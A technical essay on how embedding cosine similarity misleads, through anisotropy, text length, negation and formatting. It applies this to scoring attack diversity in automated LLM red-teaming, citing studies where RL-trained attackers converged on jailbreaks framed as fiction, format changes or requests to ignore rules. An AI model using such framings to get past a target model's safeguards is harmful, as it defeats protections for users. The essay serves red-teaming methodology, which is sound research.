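*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) shows how misleading raw cosine values can be. Tacheny tested six embedding models on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to 0 to 1. All six models ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.813 and 0.864. But pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one model and 0.189 with another. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5 percent of the pairs with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 84.5 percent with gte-base, while people had rated 24.5 percent of the pairs at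 0.8 or higher. A contamination check that takes its threshold from a study of another model is unreliable for the same reason.

A simple correction follows from the derivation. Let *b* be the average cosine similarity of random texts. If their distinctive parts are perpendicular on average, then *b* = *c*²/(1 + *c*²), and

(cosine similarity − *b*) / (1 − *b*) = *r* · *s*.

Subtracting *b* alone, as Ethayarajh did, moves the average similarity of unrelated texts to 0 but leaves the differences compressed. Dividing the result by 1 − *b* restores the scale. For a diversity score, the two steps together amount to dividing the mean pairwise distance by the average distance between random texts. The score of 0.25 above would become about 0.26 with MiniLM and 0.9 with the E5 model.

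Tacheny uses a more flexible correction, fitting an increasing function for each model that maps cosines to human ratings, based on 5,749 other rated pairs. Before calibration, between 29.0 and 73.4 percent of the pairs scoring above 0.8 were similar by human judgement, depending on the model. After calibration, the range was 78.9 to 85.9 percent, whichever of three types of function the study used.

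Calibration applies an increasing function, which can't reverse the order of two pairs, so it can't repair a poor ranking. The calibrated scale also depends on the human ratings used to fit it. On two other datasets, where people rated how related sentences were rather than how similar, the calibrated scores were too low, although the six models agreed with one another much better than before calibration. Nobody appears to have collected similarity ratings for attack strategies, so a calibrated diversity score would still measure how similar the sentences are.

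### When a few dimensions dominate

The derivation assumes that the common component is equally strong in every text. If it varies, the ranking can change. Take two related texts whose distinctive parts have a similarity of 0.8, and suppose that the component has length 3 in one and 1 in the other. Their cosine similarity is

(0.8 + 3 × 1) / (√10 × √2) ≈ 0.85.

Two unrelated texts that both have a component of length 3 reach 0.9, so the unrelated pair looks more similar than the related one.

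Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this kind of variation in the word vectors of several language models. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could compute how much each dimension contributed. In two late layers of one model, XLNet, one of the 768 dimensions supplied about 99 percent of the average similarity between random words.

A large contribution isn't harmful in itself. Timkey and van Schijndel point out that a dimension with a large but constant value only adds a constant to the cosine, while a dimension that varies a lot determines which pairs look similar. To test for this, they removed the top dimension and recomputed the cosines. In XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 2.8 percent of the variation in the old ones. The dominant dimensions also weren't the ones that mattered most for the models' predictions,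 and their values were related to word position and punctuation. Standardising each dimension (subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation) brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity.

A much broader study of whole-text embeddings, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, June 2026), tested 19 models with 19 similarity measures on seven datasets of sentence pairs. One measure replaces each coordinate with its rank within the embedding and correlates the ranks, so how far a huge coordinate exceeds the others has no effect. Parupudi calls a model crowded if a single dimension holds more than 1 percent of the total variance.

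| Model | Trained for similarity | Cosine of random pairs | Variance in the largest dimension | Crowded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 0.996 | 41.1% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.572 | 15.0% | Yes |
| E5-Mistral-7B | Yes | 0.406 | 2.6% | Yes |
| Multilingual BERT | No | 0.445 | 0.5% | No |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | Yes | 0.018 | 0.4% | No |
| E5-large | Yes | 0.696 | 0.2% | No |

On the ten models that were not crowded, cosine similarity had an average rank correlation of 0.602 with the correct labels, and the best alternative added 0.001. On the nine crowded models, cosine reached 0.324 and the best alternative added 0.055. The rank measure alone accounted for nearly all of that gain. Training mostly determines whether a model is crowded, since nine of the ten models trained for similarity were not crowded and eight of the nine plain language models were. E5-Mistral and multilingual BERT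 are the exceptions, and for both, how much other measures helped depended on the shape of the embeddings rather than the training.

In the table, random pairs have a higher average cosine similarity for E5-large than for Qwen2.5-7B, yet no other measure improves on cosine for E5-large by a worthwhile amount. This matches the derivation's prediction for a nearly constant common component. The average cosine of random pairs is therefore the right warning sign for problems with thresholds but a poor one for problems with rankings.

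To test whether the dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance from each model's embeddings. On the crowded models, cosine's average correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417 and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87 percent. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10 percent. On the other models, removing the top directions made cosine slightly worse, because those directions contained useful information. The evidence is fairly strong for short English texts, but the datasets included no long documents, so the results may not apply to long attacks.

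*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) reports that an alternative measure, recos, agrees better with human ratings than cosine does across 11 models, including general-purpose embedding models. Recos divides the dot product of two embeddings by the largest value that reordering their coordinates could produce. If the dot product is positive, recos equals 1 whenever the coordinates of both embeddings have the same rank order. Parupudi did not test recos, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But recos can't solve the threshold problem, because its values are always at least as far from 0 as the cosine.

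For a tester, the choice of embedding model matters more than the choice of measure. Even with the best alternative to cosine, the crowded models averaged about 0.38, compared with 0.602 for the other models with plain cosine.

The danger is greatest when someone averages the internal vectors of a language model instead of using an embedding model. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) did this with three code models, on 7,735 solutions to programming-contest problems in 11 languages. Even in the least anisotropic layer of each model, random pairs had average cosines of 0.74 for CodeLlama, 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 for StarEncoder. Some of that similarity may be genuine, since all the texts were contest programs. Earlier studies had used embedding similarities to look for a central programming language, and Go and the C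 family were candidates. Diera and colleagues found no central language after they subtracted the average embedding and matched the programs by length.

### Centring, removing directions and whitening

There are three common ways to correct the embeddings themselves. Centring subtracts the average embedding μ from each embedding *e* and rescales the result to length 1:

*e′* = (*e* − μ) / ‖*e* − μ‖.

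In the simple derivation, this removes *m* and restores the original distances exactly. A related method removes only the part of each embedding along a chosen direction, which can be the direction of μ or one of the directions with the most variance. Whitening centres the embeddings, finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary, and divides by the standard deviation along each, so that every direction has the same variance.

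Ren and colleagues compared these methods on five embedding models, using several hundred tasks for each. The last three columns give the change in the average score, in percentage points.

| Embedding model | Average distance, random sentences | Subtracting the mean | Removing the mean's direction | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.28 | +0.59 | +0.62 | −5.18 |
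| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.42 | +0.40 | +0.69 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.65 | +0.22 | +0.23 | −1.79 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.65 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.96 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.64 |

The mild corrections helped a little where the common component was large and did almost nothing for MiniLM. Such small gains make sense if the component is nearly constant, since removing a constant barely affects rankings. Removing the direction of the mean embedding clearly improved classification for 29 of the 38 models and clearly harmed it for none. However, Ren and colleagues had deliberately added models with long average embeddings, so this result overstates the benefit for a typical model. Whitening hurt all five models. It gives directions with little variation the same influence as directions that separate texts well, which can amplify noise.

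Some researchers argue that anisotropy does little harm or is even useful. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) found that language models performed worse when fine-tuning pushed their embeddings to be more even, and better when it made them less even. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) reviews findings on both sides, including a 2023 study by Mira Ait-Saada and Mohamed Nadif in which high anisotropy went together with good clustering. The review also warns that most evidence in favour of even embeddings relies on flawed measures. *IsoScore* (2021) proposes a replacement measure that depends only on how evenly the variance is spread, not on the average embedding.

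Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, used that score to show why uneven variance can suit a task. With instructions for classification, the model gte-Qwen2 scored 0.005, where 1 is perfectly even, compared with 0.078 for instructions about similarity. Yet keeping only 8 of its 3,584 dimensions hardly hurt its classification results, perhaps because sorting texts into a few classes needs only a few directions.

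These findings are compatible with Parupudi's. Most of them concern classifiers trained on the embeddings, and a classifier, unlike raw cosine similarity, can learn to ignore a common component or give less weight to a dominant dimension.

Centring can also make a diversity score useless. The mean pairwise distance of a large set of unit-length embeddings is 1 minus the squared length of the set's average, so subtracting that average removes the information the score relies on. After centring each set on its own average, the four distinct attacks and the four near-copies from the previous section's example both have a mean pairwise distance of 1.33. The average must therefore come from a separate reference collection that stays the same for every attacker. Even then, centring can reverse a real effect, as it does in one case involving text length.

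The style embeddings of Beutel and colleagues involve a similar correction. Their example attacks contain any component common to all text, so projecting out the examples removes most of it. Style diversity is higher than overall diversity in their results, and some of that increase may come from removing anisotropy rather than from style.

### Are cosine values arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise a more basic objection. They study a simple recommender system that learns an embedding for each user and each item and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. Multiplying one coordinate of every item embedding by 3 and dividing the same coordinate of every user embedding by 3 leaves all predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items.

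Two items with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Tripling the first coordinate gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a similarity of 0.8. Tripling the second instead gives (1, 3) and (1, −3), with a similarity of −0.8. All three versions make the same predictions, so the data can't determine which is right. Steck and colleagues show that one permissible scaling even makes every item perpendicular to every other.

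The problem arises when training penalises large values in the product of the user and item embeddings, but not when it penalises large values in each separately. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, which combine several such penalties, but do not demonstrate this.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but argues that it does not apply to models that scale embeddings to length 1 during training. Tripling a coordinate would generally change the lengths, so this constraint rules it out. Bouhsine concedes that scaling embeddings to length 1 only after training is not enough, because an arbitrary stretch may already have changed their directions. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) proves a related result for models that compare two sets of embeddings by cosine: only rotations and reflections, applied to both sets, leave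 every cosine between the sets unchanged. These don't change the cosines within a set either.

This reply applies to most current embedding models, which are trained using cosine similarity between texts, but not to averaged internal vectors from a plain language model, because its training doesn't give the angles between them a particular meaning.

It also doesn't make the values comparable between models. Training usually divides each cosine by a constant called the temperature before comparing a matching text with the alternatives. E5 was trained with a temperature of 0.01, which turns a cosine difference of 0.05 into 5, so the model can separate matching from unrelated texts while keeping all its cosines within a narrow, high range. In Tacheny's test, E5 gave 82.6 percent of the sentence pairs a cosine of at least 0.8, even though it ranked the pairs slightly better than any of the other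 five models.

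## How much of a diversity score is text length?

In the previous section's derivation, the common component was equally strong in every text. In many embedding models it is stronger in longer texts, so longer texts lie closer together. A set of long attacks can then have a lower mean pairwise distance than a set of short ones, even if both sets are equally varied. Attack length often changes as attackers learn. In one red-teaming experiment from November 2026, attacks roughly doubled in length in two of three training runs.

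### Why longer texts have more similar embeddings

Repeating a text makes it longer without changing its meaning, so repetition is a simple way to isolate the effect of length. In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, MiniLM, to recognise duplicate questions. In the trained model, the cosine similarity between "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" rose from 0.06 to 0.42 when the researchers repeated each question 100 times. Before this training, repetition tended to have the opposite effect. The training questions averaged only 14 tokens, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that embeddings spread out evenly only at the lengths a model saw in training.

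*Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) introduced the name "Length Collapse" for how embeddings of longer texts crowd into a narrow space, and attributed the poorer performance of embeddings on long texts to it. The proposed cause is attention, the step in which a model updates each token's vector using the other tokens. Attention smooths out differences between tokens, more strongly as the text gets longer.

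Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, put more weight on pooling, the step that combines many vectors into one. The common-component formula shows how this works. Suppose, as before, that each sentence has the embedding *m* + *r*, a common component of length *c* plus a distinctive part of length 1. A text of *k* unrelated sentences has the average embedding

*m* + (*r*₁ + … + *r_k*)/*k*.

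The common component keeps its full length, but the distinctive parts point in different directions and partly cancel, which leaves a vector of length 1/√*k*. Two such texts with nothing in common have a cosine similarity of

*c*² / (*c*² + 1/*k*).

With *c* = 0.5, the similarity is 0.20 for single sentences, 0.50 for texts of four sentences and 0.80 for texts of sixteen. If each text instead repeats one sentence *k* times, nothing cancels and the similarity stays at 0.20. Most real texts fall between these cases because their sentences differ but share a subject.

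Gao and colleagues tested the effect of text length on several embedding models, including bge-large. They lengthened sentences by repeating them, or by adding either the sentences that came next in the source or random sentences from the same collection. On research abstracts, going from one sentence to ten lowered the mean pairwise distance about three times as much with random additions as with repetition. Repetition still lowered it a little, so averaging mixed content isn't the only cause. Nearly every sentence kept the same nearest neighbour when repeated, whereas joining two different sentences preserved the nearest neighbour only about 70 percent of the time.

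### A trend that was mostly text length

The most thorough study of how length distorts these scores used forum posts rather than attacks. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined Liu's earlier study of two political Reddit forums. The earlier study found that conservative users' comments became more alike after December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, while liberal users' comments changed far less. Its evidence was a rise of 0.0081 in average cosine similarity, relative to the earlier trend. It computed embeddings by averaging the token vectors of DeBERTa-v3, a language model not trained to measure similarity.

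The conservative users' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. As the comments got shorter, their average similarity fell. The original analysis projected this fall in similarity beyond 2022, so it counted the later levelling-off as a rise.

Liu and Shu first cut 20,000 long comments to their opening 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so the writers and topics were the same at every length. With DeBERTa, average cosine similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. A diversity score based on mean pairwise distance would therefore fall by two-thirds, from 0.096 to 0.032. With BGE, an embedding model trained for similarity, average similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612, which lowers the distance by 29 percent. With all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend.

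Liu and Shu then ran a placebo test. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from either forum, any group and any month. This preserved the monthly pattern of lengths and removed any real trend in content. In their sample, the original method gave a difference of 0.0089 between the two political groups. The placebo gave an average difference of 0.0072, or 81 percent of the original.

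A short comment from 2019 might still differ in content from a short comment from 2024, so they also ran a simulation with fixed content. They drew every month's comments from the same pool of 8,000 long ones and cut them to the lengths observed that month. Length alone reproduced 78 percent of the difference with DeBERTa and 96 percent with BGE. The distortion was smaller with mpnet, but it could account for all of the small difference that remained (0.0032 simulated, 0.0031 observed).

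When Liu and Shu computed similarity separately in five length bands and averaged the results, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant with any of the three models.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict. On 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, DeBERTa similarity again rose with length. With mpnet, similarity fell as answers grew to about 40 words, and with BGE it hardly changed. Answers on two technical sites became longer after ChatGPT's release. This produced an apparent convergence, which the placebo fully reproduced.

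Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies that used embedding similarity to judge whether texts were becoming more alike. They rated 10 as having at least a medium risk of this error: 4 of the 19 that compared texts from a single period and 6 of the 12 that compared texts from different periods. None of those 12 appeared to adjust similarity for length. The ratings are Liu and Shu's judgement of each study's design and don't establish that any particular result is wrong.

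By these criteria, much of the red-teaming research looks fairly safe, because it compares attackers at one point in time and uses models trained for similarity. But tracking an attacker through training is a comparison over time, and two attackers can write attacks of different lengths at any point. The 81 percent figure does not apply to attacks. Reddit comments cover many subjects, while attacks on a single goal share one, and a change in strategy may affect the attacks' embeddings far more than the small shifts Liu and Shu examined.

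### When centring reverses a real effect

Centring, the simplest correction for anisotropy, did not remove the effect of text length. After Liu and Shu subtracted the average embedding and rescaled the results to unit norm, the similarity between DeBERTa embeddings was 0.337 for comments cut to 10 words, 0.026 at 40 words and 0.321 at 150 words. Very short and very long comments formed separate clusters, both away from the average embedding.

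Centring also reversed a real effect. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, people who saw one AI-generated idea wrote stories that were more alike than those of people who worked without help. Liu and Shu recomputed embeddings for the 293 stories and found the same effect with all three models. After centring and rescaling, the AI-assisted stories looked more diverse with all three.

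To see how this can happen, suppose embeddings have two dimensions and the average embedding of a large collection is (0.9, 0). Two AI-assisted stories have embeddings of length 1 at 5 and −5 degrees from the average's direction, and two unassisted stories have embeddings at 30 and 50 degrees.

| Pair | Cosine distance before centring | Cosine distance after centring |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted stories | 0.015 | 0.90 |
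| Unassisted stories | 0.060 | 0.03 |

The AI-assisted stories are so close to the average that subtracting it leaves little. Rescaling stretches these remainders to full length, and they happen to point in quite different directions. In the real data, the AI-assisted stories were also closer to the average, partly because they made up about two-thirds of the collection. A repetitive attacker that supplies most of a pooled set of attacks could gain the same advantage.

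Liu and Shu recommend measures that don't rescale after centring, such as the average squared distance from each text to the centre of its group. Subtracting a common vector moves the texts and the centre together, so these distances stay the same. This measure recovered the original effect in the stories, but it still needs a separate adjustment for length.

### Attackers that lose diversity as they improve

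In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the attacker writes several attacks on the same goal and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The attackers became much more successful but mostly settled on one approach, presenting the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which, as in earlier systems, does not encourage varied attacks.

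Two methods were meant to keep the attacker's word choices less predictable. One added a bonus for randomness in the first five tokens of an attack, and the other, OPEFO, rebalanced the training updates.

| Training | Success rate (%) | Self-BLEU | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added randomness | 83.9 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Randomness bonus | 73.4 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 83.8 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

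The bonus improved both diversity scores, but the researchers read the attacks and found only superficial variety. The attacker had replaced the novel with a documentary, a screenplay or a training course, but it still placed the request inside a harmless fictional or professional setting. All three attackers in this comparison had completed training, so the scores do not measure how much diversity was lost during training.

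*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured that loss directly. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Each training round updated the attacker twice, with success as the only reward, and then trained the target to refuse the attacks that worked. Tava completed three runs of 12 rounds each and tested the attackers on 26 harmful goals from AdvBench, with eight attacks per goal.

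The main score is Attack Diversity Retention (ADR). Let *d_b* be the mean pairwise cosine distance between attacks on goal *b*, computed with the embedding model bge-large-en-v1.5. Then

ADR = Σ *d_b*(trained attacker) / Σ *d_b*(untrained attacker),

with both sums over the same goals. An ADR of 1 means that the attacker has kept all its original spread, and 0.75 means that it has lost a quarter. Because *d_b* only compares attacks on the same goal, a long list of goals can't raise the score. A constant common component also cancels out of the ratio, but one that grows with length does not.

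Before training began, Tava decided to count diversity as reduced if ADR and its entire 95 percent interval were below 0.75 and the attacker had also become more successful. All three runs met this criterion after round 12, with ADR values of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The share of goals on which the first attack succeeded had risen from almost zero to between 58 and 85 percent. Tava decided to stop training after seeing all three runs fall below the threshold, which makes the intervals somewhat optimistic.

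### Computing a length-matched score

The attacks had also grown to 1.89, 1.16 and 2.07 times their original average length in the three runs. Even before training, distances were about a fifth smaller among the longest third of pairs than among the shortest third. Tava therefore added a length-matched version of ADR, which compares the two attackers within bands of similar length.

The following invented example shows the calculation for one goal. A pair's length is the average length of its two attacks. Each band contains a third of the untrained attacker's pairs.

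| Length band | Untrained attacker: share of pairs | Untrained attacker: mean distance | Trained attacker: share of pairs | Trained attacker: mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1/3 | 0.26 | 10% | 0.22 |
| Medium | 1/3 | 0.23 | 20% | 0.19 |
| Long | 1/3 | 0.20 | 70% | 0.16 |

Without matching, the untrained attacker's mean distance is 0.23. The trained attacker's is

0.10 × 0.22 + 0.20 × 0.19 + 0.70 × 0.16 = 0.172,

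so the ratio is 0.172/0.23 = 0.75. To match for length, give the trained attacker's distances the untrained attacker's shares:

(0.22 + 0.19 + 0.16)/3 = 0.19,

which raises the ratio to 0.19/0.23 = 0.83. The trained attacker has lost some diversity within every band, but the unmatched score exaggerates the loss because more of its pairs are long.

The same table can provide a simple length placebo. Give the untrained attacker's distances the trained attacker's shares:

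0.10 × 0.26 + 0.20 × 0.23 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.212.

The ratio is now 0.92, so the change in length would have lowered the score by 8 percent even if the attacks had stayed equally varied at each length.

### What remains after matching

Tava's bands were under 184 characters, 184 to under 244, and 244 or more. A band counted only if both attackers had at least 15 pairs in it.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
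|---|---|---|---|
| ADR, round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Length-matched ADR, round 4 | 1.29 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| ADR, round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Length-matched ADR, round 8 | 0.755 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| ADR, round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Length-matched ADR, round 12 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 95% interval for the length-matched ADR, round 12 | 0.61–0.84 | 0.54–0.751 | 0.65–0.80 |

After round 12, matching on length removes about a fifth of the apparent loss. All three intervals now include 0.75, the second by only 0.001. They all lie below 1, which is fairly good evidence that diversity fell, but we can no longer conclude that it fell by at least a quarter. Length made a larger difference earlier in training. In run 3, the apparent loss in ADR was 21 percent at rounds 4 and 8, and matching removed almost all of it.

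The matching was incomplete because the longest band has no upper limit. In runs 1 and 3, at least 92 percent of the trained attacker's pairs were in that band for the second half of training, and the comparison used only that band. The trained attacks averaged more than 400 characters by the end, so they were probably longer than the untrained attacks in the same band. Length may still explain some of the remaining decline in these two runs. Run 2 is more convincing because its attacks grew by only 16 percent, yet it lost as much diversity as the others.

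The embedding model also matters. Tava used a larger version of BGE, and in the Reddit test the smaller version was much more sensitive to length than mpnet. Recomputing ADR with mpnet would be an easy check.

A follow-up study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), found a similar pattern in three trained attackers whose attacks had grown to between 1.4 and 1.9 times their original length. Adjusting for length raised the first attacker's ADR from 0.55 to 0.68, the second's from 0.52 to 0.57, and the third's from 0.71 to 0.84. The second attacker's interval, 0.50 to 0.66, was still entirely below 0.75. But the adjusted values were unstable, because most pairs again fell in the longest band. On a fresh sample of attacks, the first attacker's adjusted ADR was 0.54 instead of 0.68, while its unadjusted ADR barely changed.

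### Did the strategies become narrower?

Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven strategies. The table gives the share of successes for the four most common, pooled over the three runs.

| Strategy | First three updates (%) | Last three updates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing, including fiction | 14.4 | 63.2 |
| Asking for the content in another format | 53.2 | 15.7 |
| Telling the target to ignore its rules | 16.8 | 7.7 |
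| Building a harmless-looking context | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The shift towards hypothetical framing matches what Bullwinkel and colleagues saw when they read their attacks. Text length doesn't seem to explain the shift, because the share of hypothetical framing rose from 11–16 percent to 62–70 percent within each of three length bands.

However, the labels come from the same embedding model as ADR. Tava wrote a short description of each strategy and gave each attack the label whose description was nearest in embedding space. If the embeddings reflect a shared opening or common vocabulary rather than strategy, the same error can lower ADR and make one strategy appear to dominate. An attack that combines several strategies also receives only one label. Tava collected no human labels, so nobody has checked how often the automatic ones are right.

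If the labels are roughly accurate, ADR misses a large difference between the runs. At the last update, 79 percent of run 1's successful attacks used hypothetical framing. In run 3, 32 percent did, while 30 percent used harmless-looking contexts, 19 percent changed the format and 17 percent tried to override the rules. Yet ADR was 0.64 for run 1 and 0.62 for run 3. This may be partly because ADR compares attacks within each goal, while the strategy shares combine all goals. An attacker could use only one strategy for each goal but different strategies for different goals. A tester would want to know about narrowing both within each goal and across goals.

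### Why padding can push attacks apart

Longer attacks lie closer together, but attackers can still raise their diversity scores by adding arbitrary text. Both results can hold because the effect of added text depends on its content.

Take two attacks whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of *s*, and add a passage to each. Let *t* be the similarity between the two passages and *w* the weight of each passage relative to the original attack. If the passages are unrelated to the attacks themselves, simple averaging gives a new similarity of

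(*s* + *w*²*t*) / (1 + *w*²).

This is a weighted average of *s* and *t*, so the additions bring the attacks closer together if *t* is higher than *s* and push them apart if *t* is lower. The table uses *w* = 1.

| Original attacks | Added passages | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies, *s* = 0.99 | Unrelated padding, *t* = 0 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Fairly different, *s* = 0.60 | Nearly the same opening, *t* = 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

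The first row shows the effect of arbitrary padding, and the second is probably closer to Tava's experiment. Average similarity between attacks on the same goal was about 0.77 before training and about 0.86 after. In this simple model, lengthening the attacks makes them more similar only if the added passages have an average similarity above 0.77, which rules out arbitrary text. The follow-up study found that the attacks' openings were converging, and that the common opening followed the dominant type of attack. It found no comparable fall in a measure based on shared three-word sequences, so the attacks had not simply become copies of one another.

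Differences in content also make length a poor guide to diversity across tasks. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 15 tasks and finds no systematic relation between length and embedding diversity. Answers to maths problems in GSM8K averaged 137 words and had a diversity score of 0.128, while answers to questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, averaged 142 words and scored 0.262. Creative stories averaged 704 words and had the highest score, 0.397. Such large differences between tasks can hide the effect of length, which is clear when the same text is cut to different lengths.

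Length matching can also remove part of a real change in diversity. If an attacker adopts a strategy that needs a long introduction, that strategy makes the attacks both longer and less varied, and adjusting for length will hide some of the lost variety. Tava's data show little sign of this for hypothetical framing. Late in training, successful attacks of that type averaged 383 characters, compared with 370 for changes of format and 397 for the remaining strategies.

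### Controlling length in a red-teaming study

One option is to keep length steady during training. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) does this with a penalty, because reinforcement learning had been making the stories shorter. The penalty is applied during training because scores from an LLM judge are hard to correct for length afterwards. A length penalty avoids empty length bands, but it could also steer an attacker away from strategies that need longer text. It would not stop an attacker from replacing useful text with arbitrary text of the same length.

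Word-based scores also depend on text length. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that the share of distinct word sequences falls as texts get longer, because a longer text has to reuse a finite vocabulary.

Several of Liu and Shu's proposed checks would be easy to adapt to attacks. They recommend reporting the average similarity of random pairs, comparing texts within length bands, repeating the analysis with several embedding models and publishing the length placebo next to the main result. For attacks, the placebo should replace each attack with another of similar length *on the same goal*, since changing the goal would change the embedding much more than length does. This requires enough long attacks from the untrained attacker, and Tava's experiment did not have them. Testers could ask the untrained attacker for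 longer attacks, though the request might also change its strategies.

A tester can run the truncation test on a single attacker by cutting its long attacks to several lengths and measuring how much the mean pairwise distance changes. If the distance hardly changes, length is unlikely to explain a large difference between attackers. If it changes as much as the reported effect, attacks should be compared at matched lengths. The beginning of an attack may contain its fictional setting but not its request, so cutting can change the content as well as the length. Repeating the test while keeping the final words of each attack instead would show whether this matters.

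## What else do embedding models respond to, and does the choice of model matter?

Vocabulary, negation, formatting, writing style and language all affect embeddings. Two attacks of equal length can be close together because they share a stock phrase, or far apart because one is full of typos. How much each factor matters depends largely on the text pairs the embedding model was trained on.

### Shared words and small changes of fact

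A search for duplicates should rank a reworded test question as closer to the original than a question that reuses the original's wording but has a different answer. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of comparison in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* with groups of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that keeps most of the original's words but changes its meaning. A model passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

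Two recent embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, passed almost every time when the distractor was about a different person or thing. They did much worse on image captions where the distractor changed only an attribute or a relation. For example, one original caption is "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building". Its paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and its distractor replaces "inside" with "outside".

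Benchmark questions can differ in this way, like the two versions of the duck problem with different numbers of eggs. A search can rank such a variant above a true paraphrase, and any similarity threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase will then flag the variant too. In a diversity score, a shared stock opening can make attacks with different tactics look alike, and new vocabulary can make one tactic look like several.

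### Negation

In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested ten embedding models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, for example by turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Cao then checked whether each model placed the first sentence closer to its negation or to the second sentence of the pair.

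| Human rating of the original pair | Negation closer (average over models) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 99.3% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 51.6% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 22.8% |

The first row may not show a mistake, since a sentence has more in common with its negation than with a sentence on another topic. The last row is more worrying because, in more than a fifth of cases, the models placed a sentence closer to its contradiction than to a sentence people had judged nearly equivalent.

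*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem with negation to how models learn meaning from context, because a statement and its denial appear in similar contexts. It further trains embedding models on contrasting examples written by a language model. Cao leaves the model unchanged and gives more weight to the embedding dimensions that best separate negations from paraphrases. These weights apply only to tasks where negation matters, because other tasks depend more on topic.

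A contamination check may therefore treat a true-or-false question and its negation as duplicates, even though their answers are opposite. Negation probably matters less for attack diversity, but the embedding may hardly change when an attacker pursues the same goal with a different tactic by asking what to avoid instead of what to do.

### Typing errors, added text and formatting

*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) compared embedding models with older text-matching measures on research papers, news articles and US legislation. One test compared each document with its summary and two edited versions. One version had superficial edits, such as random capitals, deleted characters and digits in place of letters, and the other had edits meant to change the meaning. The document should be most similar to the superficially edited version, then the summary, then the version with altered meaning.

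A second test inserted filler text or removed passages and checked whether similarity fell by the expected amount. The table also gives results for grouping documents by topic, and higher scores are better. Levenshtein ratio is based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, and Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both.

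| Measure | Edit robustness | Response to added and removed text | Grouping by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein ratio | 0.333 | 0.857 | 0.140 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.319 | 0.725 | 0.387 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.243 | 0.794 | 0.443 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.229 | 0.757 | 0.397 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.163 | 0.905 | 0.191 |
| embed-v4.0 | 0.070 | 0.789 | 0.396 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.011 | 0.794 | 0.483 |

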